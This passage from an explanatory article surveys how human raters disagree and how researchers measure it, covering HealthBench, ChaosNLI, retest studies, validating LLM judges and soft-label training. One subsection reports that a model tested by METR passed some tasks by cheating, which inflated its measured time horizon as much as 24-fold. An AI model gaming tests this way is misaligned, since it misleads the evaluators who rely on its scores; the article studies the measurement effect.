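Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled which cases split raters. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the version of the model. No medical specialty stood out, and value-laden wording in the criteria had a detectable but tiny effect. When they tried to predict splits from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, they got an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. Other researchers had reached 0.78 when predicting disagreement over images of diabetic eye disease, so disagreement may be harder to predict for open-ended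 answers than for standardised images.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians had also tagged many of the HealthBench conversations, in a separate consensus process, by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Reducible uncertainty means that context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous, so a further question might clear it up. Irreducible uncertainty means that the medicine itself is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases:

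| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Comparison group |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of cases that split divided by the share that did not. They were 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty (missing context or ambiguous phrasing) and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, with none. The odds were therefore about two and a half times as high when there was reducible uncertainty, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

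Doctors disagree about hard cases when they make the diagnosis themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia (abnormal cells). Agreement among the HealthBench physicians doesn't contradict this, because they judged whether a reply met a criterion. They could agree that a reply handled uncertainty well even if they would have treated the patient differently.

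The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conversations, including the criteria physicians applied to them, may account for some of the effect. The tags also explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed on a case. This is compatible with a large odds ratio, because physicians agreed on 72% of cases even when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous.

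Supplying missing information does not reliably reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had the same five people judge 225 natural language inference items twice, first with a written caption and later with the photograph it described. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and average disagreement did not change detectably. Raters also remained fairly confident when they disagreed, rating their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6 on items that split 3–2, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items.

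The choice of items may explain part of this result. All 225 originally had the gold label "neutral", and people can easily agree that a vague caption does not settle a question, but seeing a photograph makes them more inclined to decide. The photographs also replaced the captions instead of adding to them. Extra context probably helps most when it supplies a fact that the judgement depends on, such as a patient's age, and less when it gives people more to interpret.

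### What two ratings per case cannot separate

In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two raters, and no physician judged the same case twice. If two physicians split over whether a reply gives an adequate warning, their ratings alone can't show which of three causes is responsible. The reply may be ambiguous, so that any physician would hesitate over it. The physicians may have firm but different views of this particular reply, which statisticians would call a physician-by-case difference. Or one of them may have misread a line and would answer differently tomorrow.

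Adding raters gives a better estimate of how opinion splits, but it doesn't show whether physicians disagree with each other or are each unsure. If 80% of physicians would rate a reply "met" on any given day, a fifth of physicians may firmly believe that it fails, or every physician may lean towards "met" but say "not met" one time in five. In both cases, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree 32% of the time, and a panel of 100 would divide about 80–20. To distinguish the two, the physicians who said "not met" have to rate the reply again. All of them will repeat their rating if they hold that view firmly, but only about a fifth will if everyone is wavering.

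Physicians could have firm differences of opinion even though the physician effect is small. Two groups could be equally lenient overall and still disagree consistently about when a chatbot should send someone to hospital, and that disagreement would be part of the model's residual.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that passing inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this estimate on a study in which pathologists who read the same biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis in 53% of atypia cases. Reading a biopsy is a very different task from grading a chatbot, so the estimate is little more than a guess. They rightly make asking the same physicians again their first priority for future research.

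### Earlier studies with many raters per item

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement over natural language inference was merely noise. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and had 50 people rate each one on a slider, from definitely not true to definitely true. They removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who gave too few usable answers. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

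Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test assumes that if a pair has one true answer and people err around it, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted those ten. On most pairs the two did equally well. Where they differed, the model with several curves usually predicted better, which means the extra peaks reappeared in the ratings they had set aside.

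This is good evidence that some splits are reproducible across groups of raters. It is weaker evidence for distinct camps. Ratings that pile up at one end of a slider do not form a bell curve even if everyone roughly agrees, so a second curve may sometimes reflect lopsided ratings rather than a second camp. Each person also rated a pair only once, so the study could not show whether the people in a given peak would rate it the same way again.

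Nie and colleagues followed in 2020 with ChaosNLI, the dataset that includes the evenly split parachute item. It contains 464,500 ratings of 4,645 items. Most of the items had divided their original raters, but 1,532 are the complete development set of a related task, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a short story reached its ending. Nobody had selected these 1,532 for disagreement, and they tended to be either clear or sharply disputed. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on items with high agreement and barely beat guessing on items with low agreement, so most of their shared errors were on items that people also disputed.

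ChaosNLI's quality checks also help in interpreting small minorities. About 40% of applicants failed the five-question entry test for natural language inference. Those who passed averaged about 92% on easy items that the researchers mixed into the work, so around 8% of answers are stray even on clear items. In the headphones example, seven of the 100 raters thought the woman was definitely listening to music. Stray answers alone could account for all seven, but not for a 50–50 split.

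*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) applied the idea to photographs with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that adds human label distributions to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The researchers compared image classifiers trained on the official labels, on an average distribution for each category, and on each image's own distribution, and concluded that learning from human uncertainty makes a classifier more robust. Unlike in a toxicity dataset, the spread here measures how hard a picture is to make out, since a blurry photograph of a cat still shows a cat even if people split 60–40 between "cat" and "dog".

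*DICES Dataset* (2023) moved the focus to differences between groups of people. A large and demographically diverse set of raters judged the safety of conversations between people and chatbots. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the dataset's categories as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, describes one part with 990 conversations and 173 raters, who were balanced by gender and between the United States and India. Each question has 72 answers on average.

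This design lets analysts compare how American and Indian raters judged the same conversation. With about 36 answers from each country, the margin of error on the gap for any one conversation is roughly 23 percentage points, so smaller gaps can be detected only across many conversations. Random clicking would be unlikely to produce a consistent gap between the groups, but other factors could, for example if one group was less comfortable in English. Such a gap also would not show whether any particular rater would give the same answer again.

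### Asking the same raters again

Very few researchers check whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Annotation practitioners rarely measure it either, according to interviews in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), although one interviewee called it "low-hanging fruit" for assessing a rater's quality.

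Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, which produced the 25% inconsistency figure that Xu and Jurgens cite. They took 50 items from each of four tasks, choosing only items the original raters had disagreed on, and had people label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds. In the anaphora task, raters decide whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything. The last column of the table shows the rate at which people disagreed with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagreed with one another.

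| Task | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with own earlier answer | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

If raters had no lasting differences, two people would disagree as often as one person asked twice. In this study, asking one person twice produced 77% as much disagreement as asking two people, so lasting differences between raters explain only about a quarter of the disagreement on these items. These differences were largest for entailment, which researchers often treat as objective, and smaller for offensive language, which is supposed to be a matter of opinion.

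Sixteen people and 200 contentious items are too few to generalise from. The comparison is also imperfect, because raters who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, and a sincere change of mind looks like carelessness. But the overall figure is close to the 74.5% self-agreement that an earlier study found for hate speech over a similar interval. If HealthBench physicians behaved similarly, many of those who dissented would change their votes on a second reading.

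Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items by the cause of disagreement. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagreed with one another but repeated their own answers. If people also changed their own answers, they expected the item to be ambiguous or difficult, or the ratings to be poor. This method put 14.5% of the items in the subjective group and 36.5% in the ambiguous group. Two specialists then read items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The specialists struggled to agree with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their final classifications had no detectable relation to the measured agreement. A retest can therefore measure whether answers are stable, but this attempt to infer the cause of disagreement from stability failed.

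Inconsistency can also have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one annotator labelled the passages of several myths repeatedly, months apart. In one text, 60% of the changed labels matched the label of the neighbouring passage, against 25% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to the labelling scheme, since neighbouring stages of a conflict are easy to confuse. The other two texts had too few changes to test this, and a single annotator is weak evidence for a general claim. Still, changes that cluster between two categories suggest that the categories need work, and the annotator may be attentive.

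How consistent raters appear depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of responses on five-point scales. When they rated the same pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. For *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators twice assigned weights to the sections of 50 research papers. They ranked the sections very consistently but varied more in the exact weights. A project that needs only a ranking can therefore tolerate more inconsistency than one that relies on the exact numbers.

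### Separating what raters believe from how reliably they express it

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework with a separate term for each source of variation. They treat a label as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. The label Y that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

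Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The first two terms describe what the rater believes. μ_j is the shared interpretation of the item, and δ_ij is the lasting difference between the shared interpretation and rater i's own. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, the difference belongs in δ. Dawid and Skene's model has no term for this difference.

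The other three describe how reliably raters express their beliefs. β_j is how ambiguous or difficult the item is for everyone. ρ_i is a rater's general tendency, such as regularly missing sarcasm they would consider offensive. σ_ijt covers passing influences such as tiredness. A minority label should count as a minority view when it comes from δ. In HealthBench, δ and σ are indistinguishable because each physician saw a case only once.

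Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr, a set of 500 ChaosNLI items that four people had each labelled and explained. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels. Raters varied widely, and the fitted model implies a rate of about 2% for a rater one standard deviation below the average and 21% for a rater one standard deviation above. They were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68), which suggests that they found their own interpretations coherent even where others disagreed.

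The 7% looks surprisingly low next to the results of Abercrombie and colleagues, whose entailment items came from the same parent dataset as VariErr's. Their raters changed their answers 27% of the time. Raters can choose a different label the second time without rejecting the first, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from people moving between two answers they would accept. Seeing the original explanation may also have persuaded VariErr's raters that their old answer had merit.

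Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model of individual truths better than one of a single shared truth, but their figures suggest a mixture of the two. By their own test, individual truths should produce far more variation between labellers, and between particular pairings of labeller and judge, than between items. The estimated variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, which may only mean that some judges were stricter than others.

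The pairings also include each rater's judgements of their own labels, so part of the 0.23 may come from people favouring their own reasoning. Four raters are too few to show how much raters in general differ. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they present their diagnostic as evidence, not proof, of differing interpretations.

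### Choosing a design

For most projects, the cheapest improvement would be to send a sample of disputed and clear items back to the same raters. A rater who changes answers on the clear items is probably careless, while one who changes only on the disputed items is probably torn. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies in which consistency fell as the interval between ratings grew. Choosing the interval is therefore a compromise, because a retest after a few minutes is partly a test of memory, and one after a year may pick up real changes of mind.

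| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters per item, once each | How often people disagree, and how lenient each rater is | Whether a split comes from ambiguity, differing views or inconsistency |
| Many raters per item, once each | How large each minority is, and whether groups differ | Whether individuals would give the same answer again |
| The same raters on the same items later | Whether a minority answer is a lasting view | Why a rater holds the view, and whether it is defensible |

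A stable answer can still be wrong. The medical experts who read a causal claim into Aroyo and Welty's haemophilia sentence would probably do so again, because their background knowledge would not have changed. *From Citations to Contributions* found that an LLM repeated its own judgements more reliably than people did, and its discussion distinguishes this reproducibility from validity, meaning whether the judgements reflect the papers' scientific contribution. A rater can also repeat a label for different reasons. Some of the people in Riedler and colleagues' study kept their label but explained it differently when a photograph replaced the caption.

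## Experiments that score the same systems in different ways

A rater who gives a different answer on a second reading may have found both reasonable all along. A form that accepts only one answer hides this. That matters when developers use the answers to choose an LLM judge, a model that rates other AI systems' output in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees most often with the gold labels on a set of test items. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, showed that this can lead them to pick a poor judge, because people and models may choose different answers even when they find the same ones reasonable.

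### One answer, or every reasonable answer

In forced-choice rating, a rater picks one answer, while in response-set rating, the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. A question with the answers "toxic" and "not toxic" has three possible response sets: "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone, or both.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge should match people's response sets, because its user can then decide what to do when both answers fit. A platform for children may want to remove every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, while a researcher may want to count only the clearly toxic ones. Under forced choice, each rater makes that decision privately, and the user cannot undo it.

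Their rating model describes how response sets turn into forced choices:

O = F × E × θ*

Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful reading. The error matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one considered set reports another by mistake. The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer when allowed only one. O is the resulting share of votes for each answer, which is all that most datasets contain.

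Suppose that on careful reading 40% of raters would accept only "toxic", 20% only "not toxic" and 40% both. A quarter of this last group miss the harmless reading and accept only "toxic". When the other three quarters have to pick one answer, they choose each label half the time.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered response sets (θ*) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After errors (E × θ*) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
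| Forced choices (F × E × θ*) | 65% | 35% | – |

Without the errors, the forced choices would split 60–40. Even then, nobody could infer the response sets from the split, because firm views and slight preferences can produce the same votes.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has one option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets, so adding an option for each is practical only for short lists of answers.

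Two invented judges show how forced choice can reverse a ranking. The human figures are those of the example above, without errors.

| | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" | Picks "toxic" if forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge A | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices exactly, while judge A picks the minority answer. But judge A agrees with people about which answers are reasonable, and differs only in leaning towards "not toxic" when it has to choose. If a platform removes comments that at least 70% of raters would accept as toxic, judge A makes the same decision as people and judge B leaves the comment up. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the first two columns by summing the squared differences between judge and people, which gives a score of zero for judge A and 0.08 for judge B.

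The model assumes that all raters with the same response set for an item have the same probability of picking each answer and of making each error. This is doubtful, because a cautious moderator may label every unclear case "toxic" while a colleague does the opposite. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may violate this assumption.

### Choosing a judge in practice

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks include toxicity, relevance, factual consistency and natural language inference. In the worst case, Guerdan and colleagues report, standard validation picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one picked with response sets. (The first draft gave 34%.)

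An earlier version with eight models describes the method in detail. The researchers gave each judge every item ten times in each format, then scored the judges on two practical tasks. The first was filtering, scored by how often a judge made the same decision as people to allow or suppress an item. The second was estimating how common a property is, scored by the gap between the judge's estimate and people's. For each measure of agreement, they took the top-ranked judge and checked how much worse it did on these tasks than the best judge available.

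On toxicity, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When the judges were scored against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse than Mistral Small's. The methods agreed in some cases, such as on SNLI, the dataset with the parachute item, where Cohen's kappa and the practical measure ranked the same judge first.

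These comparisons have an important weakness, which is that no people supplied response sets. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the rest with a number β, the chance that someone who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If a share p of raters picked "toxic", the share who would accept it is

p + β × (1 − p)

With β at 0.3, if 60% of raters called a comment toxic, the simulation estimates that 72% would accept that label. For a comment that everyone called harmless, the estimate is still 30%. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for β but used the same value for every item in a task. In a yes-or-no task, raising β therefore has the same effect as lowering the cut-off on the ordinary vote. If the rule is to remove comments that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, a β of 0.3 means removing every comment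 that at least 29% of them called toxic. The simulation gives a veiled insult and a clumsy joke the same score if they got the same vote, although real response sets might distinguish them.

The judges' response sets are real, so the evidence that judges resolve doubt differently is firmer than the estimate of the size of the loss. Their estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. These values can lead to a bad choice of judge even if people never accept two answers (β of zero). In that case, choosing by one forced-choice measure led to a judge whose estimate of how many summaries were fluent was off by an additional 28 percentage points.

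Developers who have only forced choices can still improve on majority labels. Among the forced-choice measures, KL divergence with the human distribution as the first argument generally did best, and it stayed close to the response-set method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Developers can also collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small sample and use those ratings to estimate the forced-choice matrix. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as knowing the matrix exactly.

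Response sets take raters more effort, and the form must be designed carefully. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* cites survey research in which people who could tick every answer that applied tended to tick the first plausible one and neglect the rest. Its own raters judged images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" separately for each of the ten digits. A toxicity form could likewise ask separately whether "toxic" is a reasonable answer and whether "not toxic" is.

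### Different analysts, different results

Researchers who analyse a fixed set of ratings also have to decide which raters to exclude as careless, where to put a cut-off and which score to report. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each decision, run the analysis for every combination that makes sense, and publish all the results.

Three rules for excluding raters, two cut-offs and two scores give 12 combinations. If one system beats another in all 12, the choice among them doesn't change which system wins. If it wins only under one exclusion rule, readers know which rule to examine.

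Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They re-analysed a psychology study that had linked women's fertility during the menstrual cycle to their religious and political attitudes. The results depended heavily on choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as how to decide whether a woman was fertile on a given day.

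A multiverse contains only the options its analysts think of. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) instead gave 29 teams the same data and let each team choose its own analysis to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Across all 29 teams, the odds ratios ran from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31.

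The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs about the answer readily explained the differences. A paper by any one team would have reported a margin of error for its own model, but readers could not have seen how much the choice of model mattered.

The 29 teams all had the same data, so any flaw in it affected every result. They were not independent draws from a population of correct methods, so 20 teams out of 29 should not be read as a 69% chance that the effect is real. The shares in a multiverse are even easier to distort, since adding a poor option at one step can double the number of poor results. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn against including options that are not equivalent, because the inferior analyses can hide a real effect. A multiverse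 is most useful for finding the choices that change the answer, and people still have to argue about which of those choices are right.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, met a choice of this kind in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

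P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h, the probability is one half.

In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed by cheating rather than by doing the task as intended. METR published the result under three rules for counting those passes.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | What the figure describes |
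|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules |
| Drop | About 71 hours | Performance in the runs where it did not cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Tasks on which it gets a passing score by any means |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in six, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second and within it under the third.

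Each of the three rules has a rationale and a likely bias. Counting cheating as failure suits a company that wants to know what work it can hand over to the model, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have managed without one. Dropping the runs makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it would have failed most of those runs anyway, so this rule is less neutral than it looks. Counting cheating as success measures useful work poorly, but it shows how far an automatic score can mislead someone who doesn't check how the model obtained it.

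The three figures average about 117 hours, which describes none of these things. The curve uses ratios of task lengths, so a statistician might prefer the geometric mean, which is about 60 hours. Either average would hide the most important finding, that how cheating is treated changes the result by a factor of about 24. A reader who sees all three figures learns that cheating was common enough to dominate the measurement, and can pick the figure that fits their decision.

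METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, though, and they are not the ends and middle of a confidence interval. Few of its tasks would take a person close to 71 hours, let alone 270, so the two larger figures depend on extending the curve far beyond most of the data. Publishing results under several rules shows how much the choice of rule affects them, but it cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks.

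### Whether models can predict how people will split

All of these methods are cheaper if the ratings already exist. Collecting 20 human ratings per item is expensive, so many researchers have tried to make models predict the spread.

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition in which teams build such systems and test them on the same data. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe its third edition, which used four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference (VariErr). Teams could compete on two problems: predicting the label distribution for each item, and predicting each rater's answer.

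A good guess about the average helps less with the second problem. If a comment splits raters 60–40, a system can predict that split exactly without being able to identify which raters are in the minority.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won on both problems. The system gave a language model examples of how a rater had judged other items and asked the model to predict that rater's next judgement. When Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered, the raters' examples proved crucial. The system therefore needed a good deal of data from the people whose answers it predicted. Its success is evidence that models can extend a known rater's pattern to new items, but not that they can work out how a population would split without data from anyone in it.

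### Training on the raters' distribution

In soft-label training, a classifier learns to reproduce the whole label distribution instead of the majority answer. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on items from ChaosNLI, on a politeness dataset with about seven raters per item, and on the harder photographs from CIFAR-10H. They trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged large pretrained model, and repeated each comparison with ten random starting points.

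| Dataset | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft labels | KL divergence: majority labels | KL divergence: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the classifiers closer to the raters on all three datasets without detectably reducing accuracy on any of them. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but this is the figure for the photographs alone. The reductions on the other two datasets were 13% and 16%, so the average across all three is about 20%.

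Singh and colleagues also claim that models trained this way "are uncertain precisely where humans are", which their results don't support. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in disagreement between items. Kohli's models reached 0.64 on ChaosNLI items, so part of the problem may be that Singh and colleagues' classifier was so small. But even a correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

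Part of the gain could also come from new ratings correcting wrong labels rather than from the spread itself. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the two effects by training some models on the majority label from the new ratings and others on the full distribution. Training on the distributions improved accuracy somewhat, even with an average of only six raters per image. Its main benefits were that the models' probabilities matched people's more closely on difficult images and that repeated training runs gave more consistent results.

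One of the two image sets in the same study consists of artificial digits that a neural network produced by blending two digits. A second model had supplied the label distributions. When people rated the images, their majority answer differed from the second model's label on about 33% of them.

Other models easily learned the model-made labels. On the images that divided people, a small network trained on these labels matched them 88% of the time, while a network trained on people's ratings matched them 59% of the time. A tester who had only the model-made labels would have concluded that the first network was much better at recognising ambiguous digits. Agreement between models is poor evidence that either of them matches people. Digits are a simple case, since people's values don't affect whether a shape looks like a 4 or a 9.

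### Reading the spread from an LLM judge

Even without special training, an LLM judge that rates a reply from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number. Most users keep only the most probable one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the average of the distribution is more useful.

Suppose a judge gives one reply a 6 with probability 0.4, a 7 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.3. It gives another reply a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with 0.4. The most probable score is 6 for both, so they tie on that measure, but the average is 6.9 for the first reply and 5.6 for the second. In 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and types of question, the average agreed with human preferences more often than the most probable score did.

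Disputed cases played little part in that result. One of the two benchmarks had several human votes for many of its comparisons, and Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the 1,132 out of 1,814 where the votes were unanimous. They also scored the judges on all 1,814, using the squared difference between the judge's prediction and the average human vote, and a different set-up scored best. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing between two replies, it had the highest accuracy (87.3%) but a squared error of 0.136. When it answered on a five-point scale without an explanation, its accuracy was slightly lower (85.8%), but its squared error was only 0.087.

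Written reasoning narrowed the judges' distributions in every setting where Wang and colleagues measured the spread. They rescaled all answers to a range of 0 to 1. When GPT-4o scored single replies on this benchmark, the standard deviation of its answers was 0.116 without reasoning and 0.041 with it. When it chose between two replies, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 0.114 to 0.012.

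The likely cause is that the judge commits itself to one line of argument before it gives a score. If r stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the judge's overall distribution is

P(score) = Σ_r P(r) × P(score | r)

Wang and colleagues generated one piece of reasoning per item, so they saw only one term of this sum. A judge that might have argued for either side will look certain once it has argued for one. This suggests running the judge many times and averaging the results. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, their entry in the shared task. Averaging over several runs consistently improved the predictions, but selecting the run that looked best did not.

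Switching the reasoning off is simpler, and it raised accuracy in 30 of 40 cases where judges gave numerical scores and Wang and colleagues used the average. But the smaller models often did worse without reasoning when they had to choose between two replies. The accuracy of one, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

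A wide distribution also can't substitute for human ratings unless it is wide on the items people disagree about. Wang and colleagues found at best a weak correlation between the spread of a judge's probabilities and the spread of human ratings, and none for judgements of how complex or wordy a reply was. For human choices between two replies, the judge's full distribution was hardly closer to the human distribution than a single fixed answer was, although it did help with human scores for single replies.

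Some of the spread comes from a model's tendency to favour round numbers, regardless of the reply being scored. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002. The resulting distribution has many peaks, which an analyst could mistake for groups with different opinions.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistently LLM judges score the same text from one run to the next. A further problem with running a judge repeatedly is that a hundred runs of one model are more like asking one person the same question a hundred times than asking a hundred people.

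### What a model-made distribution can replace

Model-made distributions are good enough for jobs in which mistakes do little harm and people will notice them. A team with money for 2,000 ratings could use a model's uncertainty to decide which comments should get 20 raters and which should get three. Because the correlations above are low, the team should also assign 20 raters to some comments for which the model's uncertainty is low, to find disagreements that the model fails to predict.

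A model can also use existing human ratings to predict how the same population of raters would split on new items of the same kind. The winning entry in the shared task did this. Before relying on the predictions, a team should set aside some items with many human ratings and check that the model beats a simple alternative, such as predicting the average split for every item. The team should repeat the check when the topic, the rules or the population changes.

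Model-made distributions should not serve as the standard for testing other models. The blended digits show that a system's answers can closely match such a standard and still differ from people's answers on many of the images. More runs cannot make up for missing raters either. With 1,000 runs, a tester can estimate how often a model answers "toxic" to within about three percentage points, but the share of people who would give that answer might be 20 points away.

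For the same reason, a model cannot establish that a minority view exists or how many people hold it. If a model gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.3, nobody has dissented, so there is no one to ask which words they read differently or which part of the rule they think is wrong.

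## Collections of raters' written reasons

A team can ask raters who cast minority votes to explain them. The explanations may show that a rater made a mistake, read the item differently or applied a different standard. They may also show that raters who gave the same answer did so for incompatible reasons.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, discuss a natural language inference item about an author who began with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. Raters had to judge the statement that these hunches weren't realistic. Three of them answered as follows:

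| Rater | Label | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | The text gives no information on whether the hunches were plausible |
| 2 | Contradiction | The text does not state that the hunches were unrealistic |
| 3 | Contradiction | People who write about a topic usually know enough to have fairly realistic opinions |

Raters 2 and 3 gave the same label, but rater 2 reasoned much like rater 1, since both noticed that the text gives no information on the point. Rater 2 apparently treats a statement as false if the text doesn't support it, which may be a misunderstanding of the labels. Rater 3 relied on general knowledge about authors, which rater 2's standard would exclude. The reasons, unlike the votes alone, suggest that the instructions should explain what raters should do when a text lacks the relevant information and how much general knowledge they may use.

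### Separating errors from legitimate variation

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to separate raters' errors from legitimate variation (*VariErr NLI*, 2024). The four raters were three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they could give an item several labels, with a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. In the second round, at least a month later, they judged all the pairs, including their own. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. Chew and colleagues later re-analysed the dataset.

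One item says that people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the presence of Jesuits. A rater chose "entailment" for the statement that the Jesuits helped to convert them, writing that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the rater may have been thinking of another item. All four raters, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this reason. Without the written reason, the label could have been mistaken for an unusual reading of the text.

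The table shows how much survived the second round. It counts a label once per item, however many raters gave it.

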